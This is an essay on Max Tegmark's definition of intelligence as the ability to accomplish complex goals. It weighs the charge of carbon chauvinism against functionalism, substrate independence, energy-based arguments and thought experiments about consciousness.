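# Intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, and the charge of carbon chauvinism

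## Tegmark's definition and how to judge it

People have intelligence in mind when they call a child clever, a dog quick to learn or a chess program strong, but nobody has found a definition of it that everyone accepts. In *Life 3.0*, a book for general readers about the future of artificial intelligence (AI), the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) defined intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals. This "goal definition" deliberately does not mention brains, cells or carbon, because Tegmark wanted it to fit kinds of intelligence that do not exist yet and to avoid carbon chauvinism, the unargued assumption that only carbon-based things can be smart.

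Critics can object that a definition this broad includes things that are not intelligent, or that it leaves out something essential, such as understanding or consciousness. Whether either objection succeeds depends partly on facts about animals and machines, and partly on what a definition of intelligence is for.

### What the words cover

Tegmark begins with a symposium of the Swedish Nobel Foundation, where a panel of leading AI researchers argued at length about how to define intelligence and reached no agreement. The rival definitions he lists include capacity for logic, understanding, planning, emotional knowledge, self-awareness, creativity, problem solving and learning. His own definition appears in a glossary, and the neighbouring entries show how he uses it. He defines artificial intelligence as "non-biological intelligence", a phrase that anyone who thinks only living things can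 be intelligent must read as a contradiction in terms. He defines consciousness separately, as subjective experience, and it is not part of his definition of intelligence.

Tegmark deliberately leaves the word "complex" in his definition vague, because he thinks a sharp line between intelligence and non-intelligence would be artificial and not very interesting. His example is the goal of speaking. A newborn cannot speak and a radio host can, but it is unclear where to place a toddler who knows ten words, or five hundred. Since ability comes in degrees, he would rather record how much of it something has for each goal than argue over where to put the cut-off.

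This answers the quick objection that the definition would make a pocket calculator intelligent. Tegmark already accepts that point, remarking in a footnote that even a calculator is a human-level AI in the narrow sense. It has a great deal of ability at arithmetic and none at anything else. But if every degree of ability counts as some intelligence, the word "complex" adds very little to the definition. If the word does exclude some goals, the reader needs to know which ones.

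Human intuition is a poor guide to how complex a goal is. Multiplying 314,159 by 271,828 feels much harder than recognising a friend in a photograph, yet computers beat people at arithmetic decades before they could recognise faces. This is usually called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. According to Tegmark, seeing and moving feel easy because the brain devotes more than a quarter of its hardware to them, in specialised form. A goal can therefore be complex, in the sense of needing a lot of computation, yet seem trivial to the person who achieves it.

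The glossary also separates narrow intelligence, the ability to accomplish a narrow set of goals, from general intelligence, the ability to accomplish virtually any goal, including learning. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could not have beaten a four-year-old at tic-tac-toe. A later system from the company DeepMind was trained on 49 Atari games and outplayed human testers on 29 of them, but its abilities were only slightly broader. A healthy child with enough training time can become fairly good at any game, language, sport or vocation. Tegmark concluded that people won "hands-down on breadth" against the machines of 2017.

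Finally, Tegmark's definition is morally neutral, whereas in ordinary speech "intelligent" is a compliment. Under the definition, a person who is very good at hurting people is as intelligent as one who is equally good at helping them.

### Why there is no single score

If intelligence is ability at goals, and there are many goals, then there are many intelligences. Tegmark concludes that a single number such as an IQ cannot measure the intelligence of humans, animals or machines. He says there is no sensible answer to whether a program that can only play chess is more intelligent than one that can only play Go. A third program is more intelligent than both if it is at least as good as they are at every goal and better at one or more.

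Some invented scores out of 100 show why this works.

| Program | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Chess-only | 90 | 0 |
| Go-only | 0 | 80 |
| Third program | 95 | 80 |

To rank the first two programs, we have to decide how much each game matters. Let chess have weight w and Go have weight 1 − w. The chess-only program then scores 90w and the Go-only program scores 80(1 − w). They tie at w = 80/170, or about 0.47. The chess program counts as more intelligent above that weight, and the Go program does below it. The third program scores 95w + 80(1 − w), which beats both at every weight except w = 0, where it ties with the Go program. Its lead therefore doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about which game matters more.

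In general, A is more intelligent than B if A scores at least as high as B on every goal g, and higher on at least one. This ranking is a partial order, which means it leaves some pairs unranked. Under this definition, bundling the chess program and the Go program, with a switch to choose between them, would produce something more intelligent than either, which may seem strange because the bundle has no new skill.

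The rule also ranks far fewer pairs than people do in practice. If two systems are equally likely to be ahead on each of ten unrelated goals, the chance that one of them leads on all ten is 2/1,024, or about one in five hundred. With thousands of such goals, the rule would rank almost no pairs. Tegmark writes that humans control tigers because humans are smarter, but a tiger is much better than an unarmed human at bringing down a deer, so the all-goals rule does not rank humans above tigers. To avoid this, he could limit the list to mental goals, which would require saying what makes a goal mental, or he could also allow looser comparisons. His wording leaves room for looser comparisons, since he says that a program is more intelligent *if* it passes the rule, not *only if* it does.

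The case against IQ itself is weaker. Tegmark compares it to an imaginary "athletic quotient" that would absurdly award one Olympian the gold medals in all the sports. However, psychologists use one number for people because someone who does well on one kind of mental test tends to do well on the others. The general factor behind this pattern, known as g, summarises a good deal about a person. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that this gives psychologists a definition of general intelligence, and that the debate about general intelligence in machines has largely gone on without it. A single number is a legitimate summary where abilities rise and fall together, which they plainly do not in the chess-only program. How far they do so across machines in general has to be measured, because the goal definition does not determine it.

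Tegmark later co-authored *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a single score for progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a standard psychological model of human cognition, gives each a weight of 10 per cent, and adds up the scores. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, scores 27 per cent, with zero on four of the ten components. A system that scored 2.7 out of 10 on every component would get the same total but have a very different mix of abilities.

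This is perhaps only a small change of mind. The score measures how near a system is to one particular target, the educated adult, and *A Definition of AGI* reports the ten components beside the total. The pass mark also resembles the three-program rule, because *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reads it as requiring parity across the whole profile. Still, the 27 per cent depends on the equal weights just as the chess and Go totals depend on w. Nor has anyone shown that test items built for people measure the same property when a machine answers them, a question that *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* treats as open.

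### Whose goals, and what it takes to have one

Machines mostly work on goals that somebody else gave them, but where a goal came from has no bearing on how well something accomplishes it. Suppose a robot assistant with no goals of its own is asked by its owner to make the perfect Italian dinner. The robot looks up recipes, finds the nearest supermarket, learns how to strain pasta, buys the ingredients and serves an excellent meal. Tegmark expects the owner to consider it intelligent even though the goal was the owner's. On his account, the robot adopted the goal when it received the request, then broke it into a hierarchy of subgoals, from paying the cashier to grating the Parmesan.

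By Tegmark's definition, a robot can have a goal. His glossary defines having a goal as exhibiting goal-oriented behaviour, which is behaviour that is easier to explain by its effect than by its cause. His example is a heat-seeking missile. A full causal explanation of its turns would have to trace the sensor, the circuits and the fins millisecond by millisecond, so it is much simpler to say that the missile has the goal of hitting its target. He observes that nobody being chased by one would be reassured by the thought that machines cannot have goals. A falling stone is different because gravity explains its fall quickly and completely, and saying that the stone wants to reach the ground adds nothing.

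Tegmark himself calls this notion of a goal narrow. It requires neither a feeling of purpose nor consciousness, and it makes whether a system has a goal depend partly on who is explaining its behaviour. The AI researcher Rich Sutton accepted that consequence in a 2016 essay. According to Matuschak's summary in *Rich Sutton*, Sutton asked whether a thermostat is trying to achieve anything, and answered with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a system has a goal when that is a useful way to understand its behaviour. On this view, having a goal is a property of the system's interaction with an observer. A thermostat's designer may find the wiring simple enough to understand without talking about goals, while a guest who wants a warmer room may find it useful to think of the thermostat as having one.

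For most purposes this hardly matters, because observers agree about missiles and stones. It matters more for a definition of intelligence, because we would expect intelligence to be a fact about the thing itself. A defender can answer that "easier to explain" means easier for anyone, given the shortest explanations available, and that the missile meets that standard by a wide margin. This answer is probably good enough for the missile, but slow-growing or very simple organisms are harder cases because researchers disagree about which explanation of their behaviour is simpler.

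DeepMind's *Breakout* system illustrates both ideas. In the game, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. The programmers gave the system the goal of maximising the score but no information about balls or bricks. At first it missed almost every ball. With practice, it learned to drill a hole through one side of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind it and scored very quickly, a trick its programmers had not known. Tegmark writes that the system grew more intelligent in front of his eyes, though only in the very narrow sense of playing that game. Under his definition, its ability counts as intelligence even though the programmers supplied its goal.

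### The claim to include the rivals

Tegmark says his definition is broad enough to include the competing ones. Understanding, self-awareness, problem solving and learning can all be complex goals. The Oxford Dictionary defines intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills, and applying knowledge and skills can be a goal too.

This argument establishes less than it seems to. If we grant for now that understanding can be a goal, then a system that understands has one of the abilities on the list, but a system with many of the other abilities may still understand nothing. Tegmark describes a Google program that captioned a photograph "A group of young people playing a game of frisbee" and says it had no understanding of people, games or frisbees. Someone who defines intelligence as understanding would deny that the program had any intelligence. Under the goal definition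 it has some, so that definition does not include the other.

Tegmark writes that he is not claiming his definitions are better than anyone else's, only trying to avoid confusion by being clear about what he means. He advises checking that both sides use "life", "intelligence" or "consciousness" in the same way before arguing about them. In an interview, Ask Biologist's *Life 3.0*, he says he likes "this really broad definition". Such a modest claim may not give people who prefer a different definition a reason to accept his.

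### Functionalism and two ways to be wrong

Philosophers had been arguing about minds made of unfamiliar materials for decades before *Life 3.0*, and they have better names for the possible mistakes. Most of that argument concerns functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates this with an admittedly simple account of pain. Pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire for the state to stop, anxiety, and, unless some stronger desire prevents it, wincing or moaning. In humans, a certain kind of nerve activity may fill that role. If a silicon state in a Martian fills the same role, then on this account the Martian is in pain too.

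In *Troubles with Functionalism*, the philosopher Ned Block uses a drinks machine that charges ten cents for a Coke to show what it means to specify a state by its role. The machine has two states. In state 1, a dime gets a Coke, and a nickel gets nothing but moves the machine to state 2. In state 2, a nickel gets a Coke, a dime gets a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin moves the machine back to state 1. These rules fully specify the states, so state 2 could be a lever, a relay, a charge on a chip or anything else that plays that role. Functionalists claim that real wanting has the same kind of description, only vastly more complicated, though none of them thinks the machine wants a nickel.

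Functionalism replaced behaviourism, which identified a mental state with a disposition to behave in certain ways given certain inputs. Functionalism also requires the right internal states to stand in the right causal relations to one another. Two systems could therefore behave identically while only one of them had the mental state.

Block uses this contrast to define two errors. Liberalism is ascribing mental properties to things that lack them, and chauvinism is withholding mental properties from things that have them. Functionalists accuse behaviourism of liberalism. They accuse the theory that pain just is a brain state of chauvinism, because it would exclude any creature that had a mind but no brain. Block then brings both charges against functionalism. On one toy theory, pain is a state that is caused by skin damage and causes both a cry of "ouch" and a second state, which wrinkles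 the brow. An engineer could easily build a device with artificial skin, a brow and a tape recording of "ouch" that fits this description and feels nothing.

The natural repair is to require the full pattern of causes and effects that scientific psychology finds in human beings. That excludes the device with the tape recorder, but it can also exclude things that do have mental states. Speaks's summary for philosophy students, *Liberalism, chauvinism, and the problem of missing qualia* (2018), gives Block's example of Martians whose psychology works very differently from ours. The human theory would not be true of them, so it would imply that they have none of our mental states, which is hard to believe. Block's thesis is that no version of functionalism avoids both errors. Even without accepting that thesis, we can learn from the example that a condition added to exclude something without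 mental states may also exclude something that has them.

The goal definition resembles functionalism in ignoring the material, but it is closer to behaviourism in testing only for success at goals and requiring nothing about what goes on inside. Liberalism is therefore the error to watch for. *Playing Taboo with Intelligence* gives the example of a person who receives ten billion dollars from Bill Gates. That person could achieve far more goals in far more settings, but would be no more intelligent than the day before. The paper proposes dividing a system's power to achieve its goals by the resources it uses. Tegmark could answer that money is not part of the person's *ability*, but then he needs some way to separate ability from means. The skin is a rough boundary for a person. For a program that can rent more computers, it is much less obvious what is part of the system and what the system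 merely has.

A biology-only definition runs the opposite risk. If some machine is in fact intelligent, the definition wrongly excludes it, which is chauvinism in Block's sense. Carbon chauvinism is a slightly different fault. Block's term applies to a theory that classifies cases wrongly, while carbon chauvinism is assuming without argument that intelligence needs carbon. A person who assumes this could still be right, and a person who argues for it carefully, from evidence about metabolism and cells, could still be wrong. The second person's theory would then be chauvinist in Block's sense, but it would be unfair to accuse that person of prejudice.

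### What a definition is for

Both of Block's errors assume that there is a fact about which things are intelligent, and that a definition can get it wrong. *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* distinguishes two ways to define water. The first is to define the word, as the colourless, odourless, tasteless liquid in lakes and oceans. Any competent speaker can do this by consulting intuitions about real and imaginary cases. The second is to say what water is, namely H₂O, a discovery that required chemistry. Block mentions in passing a shortcut for the first method, which is to stipulate a meaning. A stipulated definition cannot get a fact of this kind wrong, so different standards apply to it.

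The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) sets out these standards. A stipulative definition gives a word a meaning without any commitment to earlier usage, so a counterexample from ordinary speech is no objection to it. A descriptive definition does aim to fit usage. It is extensionally adequate if no actual case contradicts it, and intensionally adequate if no possible case does. An imaginary machine that is too large to build can therefore refute a definition that aims to capture the concept, but not one that only has to fit everything that exists.

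A mixed kind of definition, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication, keeps the central uses of a word and stipulates the rest to make the word more useful. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies Carnap's four criteria: similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. "The time someone needs to run 100 metres" would be an exact and simple definition of intelligence, but a useless one, because it has no similarity to what anyone meant by the word. A modest loss of similarity can be worthwhile if it makes a concept more useful, as it did when zoologists dropped whales and seals from the old, loose category of fish.

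| Aim | What would count against the goal definition | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Stipulate a meaning | Inconsistency, or uselessness for its purpose | Logic, and how well the term works in practice |
| Describe what people mean | Cases that speakers classify differently | Surveys of usage, ordinary judgements, thought experiments |
| Find out what intelligence is | A better account of what intelligent things have in common | Experiments on organisms and machines, theories of how they work |
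| Explicate the concept | Lost central uses, vague terms, no useful laws or measurements | Usage, together with success in research |

Tegmark says he is stipulating a definition, and as a stipulation it does well. His book is about what advanced AI might do to the world, and for that purpose ability matters more than inner life. He points out that a person hit by a driverless car has no reason to care whether the car is conscious. But a pure stipulation cannot show that anyone else is mistaken. If a biologist stipulates that "intelligence" means a capacity of living things, the biologist has not contradicted Tegmark, and he would have no grounds for calling the biologist a chauvinist.

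In practice, Tegmark does more than stipulate a meaning. He claims that his definition covers the rival ones, and he expects readers to agree that the dinner robot is intelligent, which would be beside the point if the word meant whatever he chose. His definition is better described as an explication, and by that standard the word "complex" is a weakness. Chen lists it with "broad" and "deep" among the words that can make a definition imprecise, because people can interpret them as they please. Tegmark's answer would be to measure ability on each goal without deciding where to draw the line. That is reasonable for chess and Go, but it doesn't help in choosing which goals to include.

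The remaining possibility is that intelligence has a nature to discover, as water did. Block distinguishes structural kinds such as water and tigers, which are defined by their hidden composition, from functional kinds such as mousetraps and genes, which are defined by what they do. Human genes consist of DNA, but they are genes because of their role in heredity and in making biological products, so Martian genes might consist of something else. Block says that intelligence is "no doubt" a functional kind, but he does not argue for this in that passage. If he is right, defining intelligence as exclusively biological is the same mistake as defining a gene as a piece of DNA. If intelligence is more like water, a machine could match every human performance and still not be intelligent, just as a clear, tasteless liquid that is not H₂O is not water.

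Even if intelligence is a functional kind, the goal definition may identify the wrong function. Block describes two calculators that multiply decimal numbers. One converts them to binary, multiplies, and converts back, while the other works in decimal throughout. They give the same answer to every problem, but they are not computationally equivalent because they run different programs. A functionalist can therefore hold, without any prejudice in favour of carbon, that intelligence depends on how a system reaches its goals as well as on whether it reaches them.

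## The case that intelligence does not depend on carbon

### Sagan's phrase

The astronomer Carl Sagan (1973) used the phrase "carbon chauvinism" before Tegmark did, in a chapter of *The Cosmic Connection* about life on other planets. He called it chauvinism to assume that life elsewhere must resemble life here in some major way. In his examples, oxygen chauvinists rule out life on any planet without oxygen, although life on Earth began without it and oxygen still poisons many organisms. Temperature chauvinists rule out cold planets, although hardly any laboratory has tried chemistry at 30 or 40 degrees above absolute zero. One scientific paper argued that nothing could live on Mars because its air contained poisonous oxides of nitrogen. Sagan calculated that the supposed amount was below the average over Los Angeles.

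Sagan's complaint was partly about who was judging. In a 1973 interview with *Rolling Stone*, which Planet Pailly's *Carbon Chauvinism* quotes, he noted that the people who think life must be based on carbon and water are themselves based on carbon and water, and that this made him "a little suspicious". He did not treat his suspicion as a refutation. In the same interview he called himself a carbon chauvinist, and in the book he admitted to sharing the view "try as I might".

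Sagan's reasons were chemical. Except at very low temperatures, carbon forms a much wider variety of complex compounds than silicon or germanium, the usual alternatives. Carbon is also more abundant in the universe, and its compounds form easily. In one experiment by Sagan and his colleagues, a single shock wave through a mixture of methane, ethane, ammonia and water turned 38 per cent of the ammonia into amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. He conceded that chemists had studied carbon far more than the alternatives, but thought the difference was clear anyway.

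So a belief in carbon can rest on evidence. Sagan called anyone who held the belief a "chauvinist", including himself. Tegmark uses the word for people who take the belief for granted, which would exclude Sagan.

Sagan's reasons also concern which materials will turn into living things on a planet if nobody intervenes. An element's abundance matters a great deal there, but very little in a factory, which can refine whatever element it needs. Tegmark draws this contrast in an interview that Mind Matters partly transcribes in *Physicist Max Tegmark Worries About Intelligent AI's "Suffering"*. He says evolution has to use common atoms, save energy and make things that assemble and repair themselves. An engineer can ignore these constraints, which is why an aeroplane was easier to build than a mechanical bird. So Sagan could be right that life elsewhere is made of carbon even if Tegmark is right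 that intelligent machines need not be.

### One charge against three beliefs

Tegmark has accused people of carbon chauvinism about intelligence, life and consciousness. In his Ask a Biologist interview, he explains why he defines intelligence so broadly: "I hate carbon chauvinism, this attitude that you can't be smart" without carbon atoms or cells. In the 2017 Science Friday radio interview *What Would An A.I.-Influenced Society Look Like In 10,000 Years?*, he complains that his children's schoolbooks require living things to be carbon-based and made of cells. He prefers to call anything alive if it processes information, keeps its complexity and replicates, because a dividing bacterium copies its pattern, not its atoms. In the December 2022 interview that Mind Matters transcribes, he objects to taking it "as an axiom" that only things made of carbon or meat can have experiences.

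A person could be right about one of these and wrong about the others. A chess program accomplishes a complex goal without replicating, while a computer virus replicates but can do little else. We can't tell from either example whether anything is conscious.

Tegmark's own confidence varies too. He told Science Friday that no law of physics prevents us from building machines more intelligent than ourselves in every way. He says we don't know whether machines could have experiences, and he objects only to ruling it out in advance, which he compares to past denials that slaves or animals feel pain. Denyse O'Leary, who wrote the Mind Matters article, replies that slaves and animals exist and plainly do feel pain, whereas we have no reason to believe that anyone could build a machine that suffers. She is right that the evidence was much better in the historical cases, but having no reason to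 believe that machines could suffer is different from having a reason to think it impossible.

The charge also conflates carbon with cells. Engineers have built a simple computer out of carbon nanotubes, and nobody thinks it is any closer to intelligence than a silicon one. People who think intelligence is biological care about what cells do, such as keeping themselves alive, and rarely about carbon itself.

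### From memory to NAND gates

The positive argument in *Life 3.0* starts with memory. Tegmark explains that an object needs several lasting states to store information. A ball on a surface with sixteen valleys can record any number from 1 to 16, and it stays in its valley unless something knocks it hard enough to get it out. Four balls with two valleys each can record as much, because 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. Each two-way choice is a bit, usually written as 0 or 1. Many materials can store information, though not all can. A name engraved on a gold ring lasts for years, while a name traced on a pond is gone within a second. When someone emails a document to a friend who prints it, the same information passes through magnetised spots on a disk, electric charges, radio waves, laser pulses and molecules on paper.

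A computation turns one memory state into another. It carries out a function, which is a rule that gives exactly one output for each input. Squaring a number is a function, and so is going from a chess position to the best move or from the pixels of a photograph to a caption. A lump of matter computes a function if we can put it in a state that encodes the input, let it change according to the laws of physics, and read the output from the state it ends up in.

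One very simple component, the NAND gate (short for "not and"), is enough to compute every function, which avoids a hopeless search for a new kind of matter for each one. The gate takes two bits and outputs 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise.

| A | B | A NAND B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If we feed the same bit into both inputs of a NAND gate, the gate reverses it and so acts as NOT. Putting a NOT after a NAND makes AND, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Reversing both inputs before they reach a NAND makes OR, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1.

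These three are enough to build any table of 0s and 1s. Suppose we want a circuit that gives 1 exactly when A and B differ. The circuit "(NOT A) AND B" gives 1 only on the row where A = 0 and B = 1, and "A AND (NOT B)" gives 1 only on the row where A = 1 and B = 0. Those are the only two rows where A and B differ, so joining the two circuits with OR gives the one we want. The same method works for any number of input bits, and if there are several output bits, we build one circuit for each.

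Tegmark states that NAND gates can implement any well-defined function, by which he means any function that a computer with unlimited memory and time could compute. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that there are functions no computer can compute, however long it runs.

Nothing in the table refers to a material. Tegmark describes a NAND gate made from a battery, two switches and an electromagnet, which pulls a third switch open when the other two are closed, while chip makers use transistors. Networks of neurons can also carry out arbitrary computations. He calls this substrate independence, the substrate being the material a process runs on, and concludes that "intelligence doesn't require flesh, blood or carbon atoms".

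### What the sound-wave example leaves out

Tegmark says that he came to appreciate substrate independence through physics, and especially through waves. For sound travelling in one direction, the wave equation is

∂²p/∂t² = c² ∂²p/∂x²

where p is the change in pressure at position x and time t, and c is the speed of the wave, about 300 metres per second in air. The equation contains no other fact about the gas. Physicists were putting it to use long before they had established that molecules exist. Tegmark is careful to add that a wave still needs a substrate. There is no sound without a gas or some other medium, but any gas will do.

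Sound can travel through any gas, but it travels nearly three times as fast in helium as in air, so the material affects the equation through the speed c. The equation also leaves out absorption, the gradual loss of sound to heat, which varies from gas to gas and helps determine how far away anyone can hear a sound. We can therefore understand echoes without knowing what air is made of, but its composition matters when we want to know whether a shout will be heard across a valley.

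A circuit of relays and a circuit of transistors can compute the same function, but the transistors are much faster and use much less energy. Substrate independence is a claim about which function a system computes, not about its speed or energy use.

### The premise that connects computing to goals

Even if many kinds of matter can compute, concluding that they can be intelligent requires a further premise, that computing the right functions is enough for intelligence. Tegmark states this premise in one sentence, writing that if you can implement highly complex functions, you can build a machine that accomplishes highly complex goals. This is plainly true for chess, because a machine that works out the best move and displays it has done everything that winning requires. But a robot that cooks dinner needs physical arms as well as the computation that moves them, because simulating the cooking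 produces no food. The arms can be made of steel, so the robot needs a body but not carbon.

Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, uses Gualtiero Piccinini's terms for this difference. Pulling a cork is multiply realizable because different mechanisms can do it, though they all need certain physical properties, such as rigidity. Computation is medium independent because its parts need only enough distinguishable states. Chess is therefore medium independent, while cooking is only multiply realizable. The goal definition covers both kinds of task. It would even cover digesting grass, if that counts as a complex goal, although digestion depends heavily on the material. This gives Tegmark another reason to say which goals are mental.

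Some philosophers reject the premise because they think that intelligence requires understanding and that no amount of computing guarantees understanding, as John Searle argued with his Chinese Room. They take the result about NAND gates to apply to calculation, not to intelligence.

People who accept the goal definition, on the other hand, hardly need the universality result. If winning at chess is a complex goal, Deep Blue is already a counterexample to the claim that only carbon-based things can be intelligent. Universality adds that a silicon machine could in principle compute whatever a person can, so the material alone does not limit what the machine can achieve by computing.

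### Time, memory and size

The theorem shows only what is possible in principle, because it allows unlimited gates and time. Tegmark illustrates the practical limit with black-and-white photographs of a million pixels, each in one of 256 shades. There are 256^1,000,000 possible photographs of this kind, and an arbitrary function that assigns each one a probability of showing a cat is a list of that many numbers. Our universe contains only about 10^78 atoms, so any neural network small enough to fit inside it would fail at almost all such functions.

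Yet networks with only thousands or millions of adjustable numbers are quite good at telling cats from dogs. Tegmark and his student Henry Lin think part of the explanation comes from physics. The laws of nature are simple, so useful functions form a tiny and unusually simple group, and neural networks happen to be good at computing nearly the same group. The number of layers also matters. Tegmark, Lin and another student, David Rolnick, showed that multiplying n numbers together takes 2^n neurons in a network with one layer, but only about 4n in a network with many layers. For a hundred numbers, that is roughly 10^30 neurons against 400.

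Universality therefore does not explain why machines succeed at the tasks we care about. Their success depends on what the tasks are like and how engineers design the machines. But practical limits on computation do not favour carbon either. If every method of solving a problem takes more steps than anything could complete before the stars burn out, neither brains nor chips can solve it. To show that carbon matters, a critic has to find something that living tissue can do with realistic amounts of time and resources but other materials can't.

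### Octopuses and corkscrews

In the 1960s, long before Tegmark, the philosopher Hilary Putnam used animals to argue that minds do not depend on one kind of brain. He was criticising the theory that pain is a certain physical and chemical state of the brain. If that were true, a human, a reptile and an octopus in pain would all have to be in that same state, which Putnam thought very unlikely because their brains are so different. He found it more plausible that different physical states could each play the role of pain. This is the argument from multiple realizability, and a similar one applies to intelligence. Octopuses solve problems with brains organised very differently from ours, so problem solving cannot require the human arrangement of neurons.

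Octopuses are good evidence that intelligence doesn't require a nervous system wired like ours, but they are made of carbon, like every other animal we know of, so they are no evidence that it can arise from a different chemistry. People who argue that it can have to rely on imaginary Martians, which prove nothing about what is physically possible, or on computers, whose intelligence is the point in dispute.

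Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro argue in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016) that even the biological evidence is weaker than most philosophers assumed, because not every physical difference counts. Two corkscrews of the same design pull a cork in the same way even if one is steel and the other aluminium, but a corkscrew with a pair of levers works differently from one that uses a straight pull. Similarly, to show that an octopus and a human realise the same ability differently, one has to show that they share the ability and that their brains produce it in different ways, not just that their brains look different.

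This is a more serious problem for Putnam than for Tegmark. Suppose that silicon and neurons accomplished some goal in the same way, like the steel and aluminium corkscrews. Polger and Shapiro would deny that there were two realisations, but the silicon would still accomplish the goal, as it would if it worked in a different way. Their criticism bears on whether psychologists can identify mental states with brain states, and gives no reason to think that only brains can accomplish goals.

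Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, argues that someone can reject the usual claims about multiple realizability and still be a functionalist. How many materials can fill a role depends on how finely we describe the role, though people often treat the debate as a contest between a system's hardware and its organisation. Plenty of materials can fill the role "sends a signal when it receives enough signals", but there may be very few if the role also includes exact timing and responses to dozens of chemicals. The goal definition describes roles about as coarsely as possible, which is one reason so many materials satisfy it.

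### The argument from energy

The philosopher Paul Thagard (2022), in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, argues against substrate independence more directly. He reasons that real information processing depends on energy, and energy depends on the material substrate, so information processing depends on the substrate too and substrate independence is false. A Turing machine, the idealised computer of mathematical theory, has an endless tape and no power supply, but brains and real computers need energy, and getting it takes resources.

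Both premises are true, but "depends on" is too vague to support the conclusion. If it means that information processing needs some material that can supply and use energy, Tegmark agrees, just as he agrees that sound needs a gas. If it means that information processing needs a particular kind of material, the premises do not establish it. Thagard grants that the argument is not strictly deductive and concludes only that substrate independence fails in some important real cases. To identify those cases, we have to compare how much energy different materials use to process information.

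The brain's energy advantage over computers depends on the goal and on the computer's design. In the usual comparison, the brain runs on about 17 watts and a large computing cluster on about 2 megawatts, a figure Chirimuuta cites, which is nearly 120,000 times as much. But the two do different jobs. If a person takes two minutes to multiply two six-digit numbers, the brain uses about 2,000 joules, while a solar-powered calculator uses a minute fraction of one joule. Design matters even within one material. IBM's TrueNorth chip, made of ordinary silicon, has a million artificial neurons and runs on 70 milliwatts. At that rate, 86 billion artificial neurons, about as many neurons as a brain has, would need some 6 kilowatts. That is still around 350 times what the brain uses, and the artificial neurons are far simpler than real ones.

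Chirimuuta has since made the energy argument more exact. She calls a system practically medium independent if it has a formal description that is rich enough to account for the system's behaviour and that engineers could feasibly implement in a fundamentally different material. Digital computers meet this standard but waste energy, because a process that ignores the special properties of its material cannot exploit them to be efficient. Evolution was under constant pressure to save energy, so Chirimuuta thinks it is unlikely to have produced brains that work this way. Her evidence includes the brain's chemistry. At most synapses, the point of an electrical spike is to release chemical transmitters, whose effects depend on the shapes of particular proteins and so look harder to copy in other materials than the spike itself.

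The philosopher Zoe Drayson replies that this confuses two questions. The properties of neurons do affect how a brain computes. But to compute is to implement a formal system, a set of symbols and rules with no material properties, so the computation is as medium independent in a brain as in a laptop. Chirimuuta answers by asking why we should think that a brain implements a formal system at all. Engineers designed digital computers to implement one, but brains did not evolve for that purpose. Neuroscientists do write computational models of the brain, but a model may be abstract only because it leaves out detail. Polger and Shapiro make the same complaint, that philosophers mistake a description that omits details for a mathematical object that the brain embodies.

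If Chirimuuta is right, copying a brain into silicon may never be practical. She concludes that we should not expect human-like general intelligence without dramatic breakthroughs in bioengineering or in new kinds of inorganic computing. Her view is not carbon chauvinism, because she argues from evidence and leaves open that some inorganic material might work.

Even if brains use less energy than machines, that would not show that intelligence needs living tissue. The goal definition does not require a machine to work like a brain or be as efficient as one, just as flying does not require an aeroplane to flap its wings. Energy would matter more if we divided performance by the resources used, as *Playing Taboo with Intelligence* proposes. An inefficient material would then lower a machine's score, but not to zero, and the machine would still score higher than a brain on goals such as arithmetic.

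### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Tegmark extends his argument from intelligence to consciousness. He thinks consciousness is the way information feels when processed in certain complex ways. If so, consciousness is "substrate-independent twice over", because experience depends on the pattern of the processing, and that pattern does not depend on the matter doing the processing. The inference is reasonable, but nobody has confirmed the theory it starts from.

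Tegmark compares consciousness to wetness. A drop of water is wet and an ice crystal is not, although they consist of the same molecules, so wetness depends on how the molecules are arranged. Thagard uses wetness to make the opposite point, in a passage that Poczobut uses as the epigraph to *Czy świadomość jest niezależna od substratu?* ("Is consciousness independent of its substrate?"). Simulated thinking may not be conscious, Thagard writes, "just as simulations of ocean waves are not wet". A computer that simulates multiplication does multiply, but a computer that simulates rain doesn't make anything wet. Chess is clearly like multiplication. The two sides disagree about whether consciousness is like multiplication or like rain.

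The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Poczobut quotes alongside Thagard, holds that the brain's organisation matters, not its chemistry. In his best-known argument for this view, he imagines gradually replacing a brain. Tegmark presents the argument as a challenge to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who holds that present-day computers cannot be conscious because of how their logic gates connect. Tononi objects to the wiring, so he is not a carbon chauvinist either.

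Suppose that surgeons replace your neural circuits one after another with digital parts that reproduce exactly what the originals did, so your behaviour never changes. According to Tononi, you are conscious at the start and unconscious at the end. Partway through, the surgeons have replaced the circuits for the upper half of your visual field. If you noticed that half the scene had vanished, you could say so, but then your behaviour would have changed. So if Tononi is right, as each part of your experience disappears, something must also make you deny the change or forget that things were ever different. Chalmers and the AI researcher Murray Shanahan find that hard to believe.

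It is strange, but perhaps not impossible. Tegmark describes patients with hemineglect, a result of brain damage, who miss half of what is in front of them and do not realise that anything is missing. They are not an exact parallel, since their behaviour changes (they leave the food on one side of the plate), but they show that such a loss can go unnoticed. Shanahan also admits that the argument would count against any theory on which something can act conscious without being conscious. Tegmark warns against concluding from this that behaviour is all that matters, because people who are dreaming are conscious without acting conscious.

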